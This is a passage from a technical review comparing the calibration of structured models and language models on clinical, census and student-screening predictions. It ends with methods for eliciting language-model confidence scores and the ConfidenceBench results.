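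Binning looks much better when judged by ECE. On the classical models with two outcomes, a method that sorts predictions into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions reduced ECE the most, by 2.4 percentage points, but had the worst Brier score of any method. On the images with 1,000 classes, the same method reduced ECE by 2.8 points but lowered accuracy by 74 points.

Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose 100 patients have a stated risk of 60% and 50 of them return, while another 100 have a stated risk of 70% and 80 return. Both stated risks are off by ten points, but a bin that covers both groups has an average stated risk of 65% and an observed frequency of 65%, so its gap is zero. Narrower bins avoid this but contain fewer cases, so chance alone can produce a gap. With ten patients whose true risk is 50%, the observed frequency will miss 50% by about 12 points on average, even if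 the model's estimate is exactly right.

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular tasks with two outcomes. A constant forecast, the equivalent of Model A, had the best average rank on a measure similar to ECE.

Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that the need for recalibration varies greatly by model. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, and seldom helped CatBoost or TabICL, a tabular foundation model. Averaged over all 21 classifiers, Venn–Abers reduced log loss by 14% and Platt scaling reduced it by 10%, even though Platt scaling helped in only half of the cases. These averages look better than CalArena's partly because log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that correcting a few very bad forecasts can account for most of the average reduction. The comparison also slightly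 disadvantages recalibration, because holding out cases to fit the correction left fewer for training the model.

Tabular foundation models also seem to do well on ECE. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), the best of them had an ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.037 for the best classical method. The inputs were numerical summaries that other networks had produced from data such as images, so the result may not hold exactly for ordinary records.

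### Slope and intercept

Medical researchers usually describe calibration with a slope and an intercept. They fit the Platt scaling formula to held-out predictions, but report the slope *a* and intercept *b* instead of using them to correct the model. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a stated risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a stated risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means that the stated risks are not extreme enough. The intercept is the true log-odds for patients with a stated risk of 50%, because their stated log-odds are zero. If the intercept is −1.10, their true risk is 25%. Some researchers instead hold the slope at 1 when they fit the intercept, which then measures whether the stated risks are too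 high or too low on average.

Neither the slope nor the intercept is enough alone. A model that triples everyone's odds has a perfect slope of 1, but an intercept of −1.10. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers using the slope treated it explicitly as a measure of calibration. Even when the slope and intercept are both perfect, middling risks can be too high and extreme ones too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore recommend plotting stated risks against observed frequencies. They also recommend reporting AUROC, but show why it can't replace the plot. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for this risk. Dividing all the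 model's risks by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no patient would reach the threshold.

### Three clinical models from 2026

Three medical studies show how much calibration can vary in small samples. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* (Lim and Kim, 2026) predicted which of 414 patients at a hospital in Seoul would have good brain function six months after a cardiac arrest. *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue* (Wang and Chen, 2026) used working hours and health checks to identify fatigued workers among 314 employees of a Taiwanese manufacturer. *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for depressive symptoms among 1,146 Chinese adults with lung disease, keeping 229 for testing. All three studies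 used logistic regression and XGBoost, a common form of boosted trees.

| Calibration slope on held-out predictions | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Kim | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.36 (random forest) |
| Wang and Chen | 0.56 | 1.64 | |
| Cheng and colleagues, different predictors for each model | 0.918 | 0.374 | 0.858 (Bayesian) |
| Cheng and colleagues, same 20 predictors | 0.613 | 0.680 | 0.645 (Bayesian) |

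The cardiac arrest models did well. XGBoost had a calibration intercept of −0.08, a slope near 1, and a Brier score of 0.050. The random forest had the highest AUROC of the three, 0.983, but the worst calibration. The task was easier than most because the predictors included neurological examinations up to 48 hours after the arrest, which separated the two groups of patients very well.

In the fatigue study, XGBoost's probabilities were too close to the overall fatigue rate of 25%, while logistic regression's were too far from it. XGBoost's intercept of 0.78 and slope of 1.64 imply that about 69% of workers with a predicted probability of 50% were fatigued, but only 6% of those with a predicted probability of 10%. For logistic regression, with an intercept of −0.49, the corresponding figures are 38% and 15%. Both models were about right for workers near the overall rate. The error matters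 when a threshold determines who gets priority. Wang and Chen gave top priority to workers with a predicted probability of at least 55%, and 79% of that group were fatigued.

Logistic regression was probably overconfident because it had 25 numbers to fit and the data included only 78 fatigued workers. Wang and Chen calculated that a reliable model would need roughly 1,000 to 3,400 participants. XGBoost's higher probabilities were too low, likely because of the restrictions that kept it from fitting the small sample too closely. The extra weight that Wang and Chen gave fatigued workers in training can't explain this, because it would push the probabilities up.

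The effect of reweighting is clearer in *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, a study of the shapes of herniated spinal discs. The shapes of interest made up 74% of cases, but the developers gave the two groups equal total weight. That should divide the predicted odds by about 2.9. Correcting for this requires an intercept of about 1.05, and the reported intercept was 0.999. The model's Brier score was 0.218, worse than the 0.192 that a constant forecast of 74% would have scored.

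The Chinese study shows why calibration shouldn't be judged on training data, where its logistic regression and Bayesian model looked almost perfect. An ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data used to fit it, so checking them on that data is uninformative. On the 229 held-out people, XGBoost's slope was only 0.374, a sign of severe overfitting. But when the researchers gave all three models the same 20 predictors, logistic regression's slope fell from 0.918 to 0.613 and XGBoost's became the closest to 1. A test on 229 people is too small to establish which type of model is better calibrated.

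### When the cases change

Cheng and colleagues describe their test as external validation, but they split one pool of participants at random. Van Calster and colleagues reserve that term for tests on people from a different place, period or setting. The slopes in the Chinese study therefore reflect overfitting and chance, and do not show how the models would perform elsewhere. The main results of the other two studies come from cross-validation, in which each person's prediction comes from a model trained on the rest of the same group. CalArena also takes the cases for fitting and testing a correction from the same dataset. All these tests compare scores with known outcomes, so they provide strong evidence about similar cases, but their evidence about different cases is weak.

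A structured model's output doesn't show whether the cases have changed. Tabular foundation models share this weakness because their synthetic training tasks always draw the labelled records and the new cases from the same source. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a separate monitor for these models in *When to Trust a PFN*. It takes a batch of new, unlabelled cases and briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on that batch while staying correct on a trusted set of labelled cases. These two goals conflict if the new cases resemble the trusted ones, so if the model can easily meet both, the new cases are probably different and the monitor raises an alarm.

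The monitor sets its threshold for "too easy" by first running the same procedure on batches known to be normal. With 99 of these batches and a 5% test level, the chance of a false alarm on a normal batch is at most 6%, provided that users fix all the settings in advance. Across 14 datasets, the monitor matched or beat 15 existing methods at detecting harmful changes and raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones. It has no similar guarantee of detecting a harmful change, because the proof of detection covers only very large shifts and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

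The monitor checks whole batches, so it can't identify which predictions are wrong. It also can't detect a change that leaves the records the same. If a new treatment halved every patient's readmission risk without changing their records, the batch would look normal and the model would keep predicting the old risks. Someone would have to record which patients were readmitted to discover that the predicted risks were now twice as high as they should be.

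## Both kinds of model tested on the same records

A language model can also make the kind of prediction a structured model makes. Researchers write a record out as text, ask the model for the chance of a particular outcome, and compare its answers with what happened. They take the probability either from token confidence, usually the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no", or from stated confidence. These tests are the most direct comparison available because both kinds of model predict the same outcomes for the same people. The tests favour structured models in one way, because every outcome is fixed in advance and nobody has to judge free text.

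### Early tests

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) compared 17 language models with two structured models, logistic regression and XGBoost. The main task was to predict from ten facts whether a person in the 2018 US census survey earned more than $50,000. The structured models learned from the records of 1.5 million people, which included the correct answers, while the language models were given no solved examples. The researchers tested all the models on another 160,000 people.

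| Model | Source of the probability | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Model output | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | Model output | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | Token confidence | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated confidence | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | Token confidence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Token confidence | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
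| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Stated confidence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, so they had evidently learned a good deal about who earns what from their training text. Their token probabilities were much less useful. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so forecasting 37% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than GPT-4o mini's 0.24.

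Whether a model was underconfident or overconfident depended on how developers had trained it. Base models gave probabilities clustered around 50%, which was too cautious. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but on average the base version was underconfident by 7 percentage points and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show the same pattern.

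Asking tuned models to state a number usually improved their calibration and slightly worsened their ranking. On each of five census tasks, at least one language model was well calibrated, but it was a different model each time, so picking the right one would have required labelled cases. Calibration also varied between groups. In the worst case, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income.

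Medical records were harder for the generative models. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked the models to estimate the probability of sepsis, an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. Physicians had established the true diagnoses by reviewing the charts. The mean AUROC was 0.50 for token confidence and 0.51 for stated confidence, where 0.50 is chance.

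All the token probabilities lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so their expected calibration error (ECE) was roughly the distance between one third and the share of patients who had the disease. Mistral's ECE was 0.21 for heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, but only 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% had. XGBoost, trained on the same patients' records, had an ECE of 0.09 for sepsis, so Mistral's nearly constant score looked slightly better calibrated, although it carried almost no information about who was ill.

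Gao and colleagues also trained XGBoost on the numbers in each language model's last layer, which are its internal representation of the record, instead of on the original fields. For sepsis, this version ranked patients almost as well as XGBoost trained on the fields. The language model therefore still held most of the relevant information after the record was converted to text. XGBoost, fitted to labelled patients, turned that information into a usable risk estimate, which the language model's own answers did not provide.

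Larger models did somewhat better, but still far worse than boosted trees. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared them on predicting which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and which emergency patients at a Boston hospital would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The trees learned from each hospital's own records. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received 1,500 records from each hospital and had to give a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct.

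| | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, shown five labelled cases | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

GPT-4's discharge forecasts scored no better than a forecast of 50% for everyone, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 barely separated the patients who were moved there from those who weren't (AUROC 0.517), yet its Brier score of 0.06 was close to the trees' 0.042. As with readmission, the outcome is rare, so low forecasts for everybody earn a good Brier score. If 6% of patients moved to intensive care, a forecast of zero for every patient would score 0.06. GPT-4 ranked the patients better than GPT-3.5 did but had a much worse Brier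 score.

### Few patients and many columns

The structured models in those tests learned from hundreds of labelled cases or more, but some hospitals have only a few dozen for a rare disease. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) therefore compared the two kinds of model on 10, 20 and 50 labelled patients. Both authors work at TinyPred, a Paris company that, judging by its name, has a stake in the result. The three datasets covered deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and types of acute leukaemia. All three appeared after the language models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

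GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B read labelled patient records in the prompt and predicted the outcome for a new patient. With ten labelled patients, they ranked new cases significantly better than every conventional method, including two tabular foundation models, on all three datasets. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, and the conventional methods needed about 50 patients to do as well. The language models' results also depended much less on which patients were chosen, while a conventional method could do well with one set of ten and badly with another.

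The language models' advantage came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the column names with codes, rescaled the numbers and removed all mention of medicine, the language models fell to the level of the conventional methods. In the sepsis data, giving each column the name of its neighbour reduced performance more than removing the names did, perhaps because the model then applied its knowledge to the wrong measurements.

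The raw probabilities were nevertheless unusable. Nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, and the Brier scores were very poor. Recalibration on the same few labelled patients brought the Brier scores level with those of the best conventional methods. However, the conventional methods were not recalibrated, and Bigan and Dufour had trained three of them with class weights, which distort probabilities. The recalibrated curves also varied a lot from one training set to another. Ten labelled patients can be enough to produce a good ranking but are too few to establish what actual probability a score of 80% corresponds to.

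Tabular foundation models have this limit too. In simulations where the true risks were known, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) found that they needed as much data as logistic regression to give calibrated risks.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki examined what happens when a table gains columns. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the labelled rows and the test rows in one message and asked for a class for each test row. Claude had no tools and could not run code. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops models for tables, the kind of model the paper recommends.

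Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked for memorised data by withholding every example of one class from the prompt. A method that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class it has never seen. Claude still produced the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers, so they dropped the contaminated datasets from the main analysis. On the remaining 11, Claude's accuracy was on average only 42% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common class to that of the best conventional method.

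They then tested five explanations. Moving the classes further apart helped Claude less than it helped the conventional methods. Rounding the numbers and asking for fewer predictions at once made no difference. When they included the answer as one of up to 60 columns, Claude found and copied that column almost without error, so it could read the table.

Only the number of columns explained the failure. The researchers replaced each dataset's columns with random mixtures of them, varying the number of mixtures from one up to the original number of columns. As the number increased, the eight conventional methods performed the same or better, while Claude got worse. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. The same happened on 20 artificial tasks with only two underlying dimensions when the researchers spread those dimensions across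 as many as 64 columns.

This is consistent with Bigan and Dufour's study, which used sepsis data with 20 columns. A random mixture of blood pressure and age has no medical meaning, so Claude had to find the pattern in the numbers alone. The language models in Bigan and Dufour's study also lost their advantage once all the medical context was gone.

Claude's written explanations were a poor guide to its predictions. On the 20 artificial tasks in their original two-column form, the researchers asked Claude for its predictions and the rule behind them, then plotted what the stated rule would predict. In six tasks, both the predictions and the rule fitted the data. In four, the predictions were mostly right but the rule was wrong, and in the other ten, both were wrong. Sometimes Claude wrote that it would guess, and sometimes it gave a plausible rule but predicted something else. A reviewer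 who trusted predictions because they came with a convincing explanation could therefore miss many errors. The researchers asked for classes, not probabilities, so the study doesn't measure calibration.

### Screening 6,395 students

The most detailed comparison is in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2024, 6,395 undergraduates at Huangshan University in China filled in several mental health questionnaires. The models had to predict who would score at least 53 on one of these, a depression scale, using sex, age and 12 scores from the others. A score that high is a reason for further assessment, not a diagnosis. The language models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched off.

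The researchers trained the structured models on 1,560 first-year students and used another 391 first-years to recalibrate XGBoost and choose thresholds. They tested every model on 2,186 second-years, of whom 24.4% had a high depression score, and tried four prompts for each language model. The two best combinations of model and prompt were GPT with one example student from each group and Gemini with two from each, and the researchers then tested these on 2,258 third-years.

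| Second-year students | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Brier score if each ECE bin were corrected | Best threshold on first-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.045 | at most 0.127 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.818 | 0.157 | 0.141 | at most 0.137 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.834 | 0.167 | 0.187 | at most 0.132 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | 0.174 | 0.204 | at most 0.132 | 0.466 |

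A constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.184, and only XGBoost was far ahead of that. Logistic regression ranked students about as well as XGBoost but had the worst Brier score in the table because of class weighting. Only 16.3% of the first-years had a high score, so giving students with and without high scores equal total weight multiplied the predicted odds by about 5.1. Undoing this would take a calibration intercept of about −1.64. The measured intercept was −1.39, probably because high scores were more common among second-years than the model would have predicted without the weighting. A student with a predicted risk of 50% actually had a risk of about 20%. Dividing the odds by 5.1 would have removed most of the error without any new data.

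The comparison was also unequal because only XGBoost had been recalibrated. The fifth column gives an estimate of how much this matters. Shifting all the forecasts in each ECE bin by that bin's average gap would lower the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, which for GPT is 0.141², or 0.020. The four scores could then all lie between about 0.127 and 0.137, though a real correction fitted on other students would do somewhat worse. Even so, most of XGBoost's lead in Brier score came from calibration, and its lead in ranking was small.

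The language models' probabilities depended heavily on the prompt. Gemini's Brier score was 0.294 with the simplest prompt and 0.167 with four examples, but its AUROC barely changed (0.814 and 0.834). *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* also found large differences between prompts when language models predicted deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. Claude Haiku with the simplest prompt had the lowest ECE of the 12 combinations of language model and prompt (0.061), but also the lowest AUROC (0.624). With one prompt, 140 of Gemini's 2,186 outputs were unusable because they contained no valid probability.

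#### Thresholds

Yang and colleagues chose each model's best threshold by maximising the sum of sensitivity (the share of high scorers flagged) and specificity (the share of other students not flagged). For a calibrated model, this threshold equals the frequency of the outcome. That frequency was 16.4% among the 391 first-years, and XGBoost's best threshold was 0.174. Logistic regression used class weighting, which makes the two groups count equally, so its best threshold should be near 0.5, and it was 0.466. The thresholds for GPT and Gemini, 0.38 and 0.50, could not have been calculated from the models' training and had to be found by testing them on labelled students.

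With a threshold of 0.5 for every model, XGBoost flagged only 32% of the second-years with a high score. At its own threshold it flagged 87%, but specificity fell from 98% to 62%. The choice of threshold also changed which model ranked first on macro-F1, the study's main measure. Macro-F1 combines the share of flagged students who are true cases with the share of true cases flagged, does the same for non-cases, and averages the two results. At 0.5, GPT led XGBoost by 0.732 to 0.674. At each model's own threshold, Gemini came first with 0.730. At thresholds chosen to give a specificity of about 80%, XGBoost came first with 0.738.

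The numbers of third-year students, scaled to 1,000, show what these choices would mean for a counselling service.

| Model and threshold | High scorers flagged | Others flagged | High scorers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost at 0.5 | 74 | 17 | 205 |
| XGBoost at 0.174 | 245 | 303 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini at 0.5 | 183 | 129 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash at 0.5 | 202 | 147 | 78 |
| Logistic regression at 0.5 | 219 | 202 | 60 |

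#### Asking again

A fitted XGBoost model gives the same student the same probability every time. Yang and colleagues sent each third-year student's record to each of the two language models, GPT and Gemini, ten times. GPT's probability crossed 0.5 at least once for 532 of the 2,258 students (23.6%), so whether the system flagged them depended on which call it used. Gemini's label changed for 34 students (1.5%). Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero did not clearly reduce these changes. In a sample of 400 students with five calls each, 15.5% of GPT's labels changed at temperature zero and 16.5% at the original setting of 0.1.

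Gemini's steadiness didn't make its probabilities better. Its Brier score on the third-years was 0.167, compared with GPT's 0.160 and XGBoost's 0.147.

GPT's unstable cases were mostly close to the cut-off. The label changed for all 47 students whose median probability was within 0.05 of the cut-off, but for only 51 of the 1,497 whose median was at least 0.20 away. This suggests sending cases near the cut-off to a person, and Yang and colleagues calculated what that would have achieved.

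| Students sent for review | Share of all students | Unstable cases caught | Unstable cases among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median within 0.10 of the cut-off | 7.8% | 31% | 17.6% |
| Median within 0.20 of the cut-off | 33.7% | 90% | 3.4% |

Catching most of the unstable cases therefore meant reviewing a third of the students, and finding each median took ten calls per student. The analysis counted unstable labels, not wrong ones, so a student whom GPT wrongly cleared in all ten calls would pass both filters. Taking the majority label from the ten calls raised macro-F1 only from 0.730 to 0.734, a difference that could be due to chance.

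All the students came from one university, and the anxiety questionnaire used as an input overlaps heavily with the depression scale. The exact scores may not carry over to other settings, but the effects of class weighting and unequal recalibration would.

### Language models fitted to outcomes

In most of these tests, the structured models had far more labelled cases to learn from than the language models did. Testing whether this explains the gap requires fitting language models to labelled outcomes too.

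*GLoC-EHR* (2026) tests the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without training on hospital outcomes. Without that training, Qwen and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B ranked patients far worse than every trained model did. Having them write out their reasoning first lowered their AUROC further. The trained Qwen also answers yes or no in words, and its probability comes from those words, so the training made the difference, not the output format.

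*TRIAGE* (2026) tested a larger and more recent model, GPT-5.1, on hospital measurements taken at irregular times. Without training on the task, GPT-5.1 scored 7 points below a specialised neural network on one dataset and 47 points below on another. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure suited to rare outcomes. *TRIAGE* also fine-tuned a language model on the task. This model ranked patients about as well as the specialised networks, averaging 55.3 points against 55.5 for the best of them, and it still wrote out its reasons.

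That fine-tuning improved calibration much less. The mean ECE was 0.180, not far below the 0.239 of an untrained open model, gpt-oss-120b. TRIAGE had the lowest ECE and Brier score of the methods compared, on all five datasets, only after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The reward can target calibration directly. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used the log score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so the language model had the same objective as a logistic regression.

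With enough labelled cases, an older language model can be about as reliable as boosted trees. In *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted several models to about 139,000 past scan appointments at a Toronto children's hospital. One was ClinicalBERT, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. After recalibration, ClinicalBERT gave 64 later appointments a no-show probability above 90%, and patients missed 59 of them (92%). For XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, the figure was 89 of 96 (93%).

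Both figures are probably too good. The hospital's software replaced the time of a missed appointment with the time at which staff recorded it as missed. In the data, 5.7% of afternoon appointments were no-shows but only 0.4% of morning ones, so the recorded hour may have partly revealed which appointments were missed. Because this problem affects both models, the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the accuracy of either.

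With fewer cases, fine-tuning did not bring every language model level with boosted trees. Ooi, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025), in *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)*, fine-tuned three open language models on 2,716 children to predict which would return to the emergency department with asthma, then tested them on 1,237 later patients. Two kinds of boosted trees had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.71. The smallest language model, DistilGPT2, also reached 0.70, but the two Llama models reached only 0.61 and 0.58. Boosted trees seem to make better use of a few thousand records than a language model with billions of parameters.

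In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a logistic regression fitted to word frequencies in the text best predicted how people would react to social media posts. Its Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.329 for an agent based on GPT-5.2 (lower is better). Structured models that used fields instead of text classified the reactions less accurately than the GPT-5.2 agent did.

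*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested models on deciding whether content was harmful. GPT-6-Luna had an ECE of 0.103 and a Brier score of 0.108. A simple supervised classifier did better, with 0.042 and 0.091, and Jev, a model with no supervised adaptation to the task, did better still, with 0.034 and 0.073. Supervised adaptation helped another model, Kev, rank cases much better, raising its AUROC from 0.835 to 0.934, but its ECE hardly changed (0.121 to 0.119).

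The main difference between the two kinds of model in these tests is therefore whether they were fitted to labelled outcomes, which matters more than whether they output a number or a word. Fitting usually improves ranking, but it reliably improves calibration only when the training objective rewards accurate probabilities or someone recalibrates the scores afterwards. Training structured models with log loss normally improves both, but class weighting can make their probabilities inaccurate too.

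### Newer models, reasoning and tools

Most of these studies used small or older language models, and many switched off reasoning or gave the models no tools, so the gap may be smaller for current systems. In November 2026, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* examined forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Without recalibration, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, much better than the 0.193 for a constant forecast. Claude's recalibrated forecasts scored best, at 0.091. Some of this success may come from recall rather than prediction, because a model's training text can include reports of whether a trial was completed.

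Reasoning alone did not produce sensible probabilities. DeepSeek, in its default thinking mode, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the constant forecast's until Platt scaling lowered it to 0.148. Over six runs on 150 trials, its forecast switched between 0% and 100% for 21% of the trials. The other three models' forecasts typically varied by only about two percentage points.

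Giving the language model tools could change the comparison more. A model that can run code could fit boosted trees to a table and report their probabilities, which would be as good as those of any other structured model fitted to the same data. Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded tools to measure the language model alone, so Claude's trouble with wide tables is weak evidence of how a model with tools would perform.

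## Experiments that ask language models how sure they are

When a language model predicts a fixed outcome such as readmission, its confidence score is a forecast of that outcome, but when it answers a question in its own words, the score has to estimate whether the answer is right. Experiments on these estimates have given very different results. On one test, the best models rated their answers about as well as a person did. On another, a strong model's ratings implied that it would solve six times as many problems as it did. The results differ partly because researchers obtain and grade the scores in different ways, and partly because some questions are harder than others.

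### Three kinds of confidence score

The simplest score is stated confidence, which takes one extra line in the prompt. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer, and tell the model that 25 means a random guess among the four options. This works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost. The numbers are coarse, though, and no threshold can separate answers that share a score. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one dataset, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

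Token confidence needs no extra text, but the company that runs the model has to release its token probabilities, and many companies restrict access to them. Long answers have a lower total probability than short ones, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\text{token confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. As explained earlier, written reasoning distorts this score. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this distortion when they compared token and stated confidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

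Merdjanovska and colleagues combined the two scores by averaging the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model has a 0.6 probability of writing "95" and a 0.4 probability of writing "80", its score is 89. This method removes most ties without running the model again, and it worked best of those they compared.

Agreement across samples requires only the answers themselves, but the user pays for each one, so ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Someone also has to decide which answers count as the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups:

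$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the samples in group *k*. If seven of ten samples give a dose of 40 mg and three give 400 mg, the entropy is 0.61. If those three samples instead each give a different dose, the entropy rises to 0.94, although the most common answer still has 70% of the samples. If all ten samples give the same wrong dose, the entropy is zero, so this method, like agreement, misses errors that the model repeats every time.

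Much of this research tests a claim from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence score. This worked fairly well, and it worked better with larger models and when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. However, Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested base models, and the GPT-4 plots described earlier show that further training can damage calibration.

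### How the choice of method changes the result

Later studies disagree about which score is best. Kim and Kang (2026) recount in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that one group found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token confidence better on less common questions, and a third found agreement better than stated confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) partly attributes conflicting findings about what models know to the variety of methods used.

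Kim and Kang tested this directly. They had five open models answer questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a short answer and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then measured the token probabilities of each answer, changing only the text that came before it and keeping the answers, stated probabilities and grades fixed.

| Score for the same answers | Mean score | AUROC | ECE |
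|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Token confidence ranked the answers much worse than stated confidence did after the bare question, but better in the original prompt. Which of the two did better changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only changes too large to be due to chance. The average ECE of token confidence was nearly the same with both prompts, although its scores were too low in 18 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 in the original prompt.

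Most of the change came from the instruction. When the prompt also asked for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, token confidence ranked answers as well as stated confidence did. The effect also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. In a multiple-choice format, it was small and never changed which score ranked answers better. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

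Anyone who uses a threshold should fit it with exactly the prompt the system will use, because the average answer would fail a cut-off of 0.5 in one of these contexts and pass it in the other.

Stated confidence also depended on wording. On a set of trivia questions, a correct answer scored 11 points higher in its standard form than under another accepted name. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, a right answer scored only 6 points higher on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs the right answer scored lower.

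The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measured the area under the curve. A coarse score allows only a few cut-offs, so the curve has gaps. Agreement across samples ranks as the best method when straight lines fill the gaps, but as the worst when steps do. Steps are fairer, because a user who wants to reject 30% of the answers can't do so if the available cut-offs reject 10% or 55%.

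### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, provides the most favourable evidence for stated confidence. They asked 15 models the same 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each.

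The fourth column below gives the score each model would have earned by stating its own overall accuracy for every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
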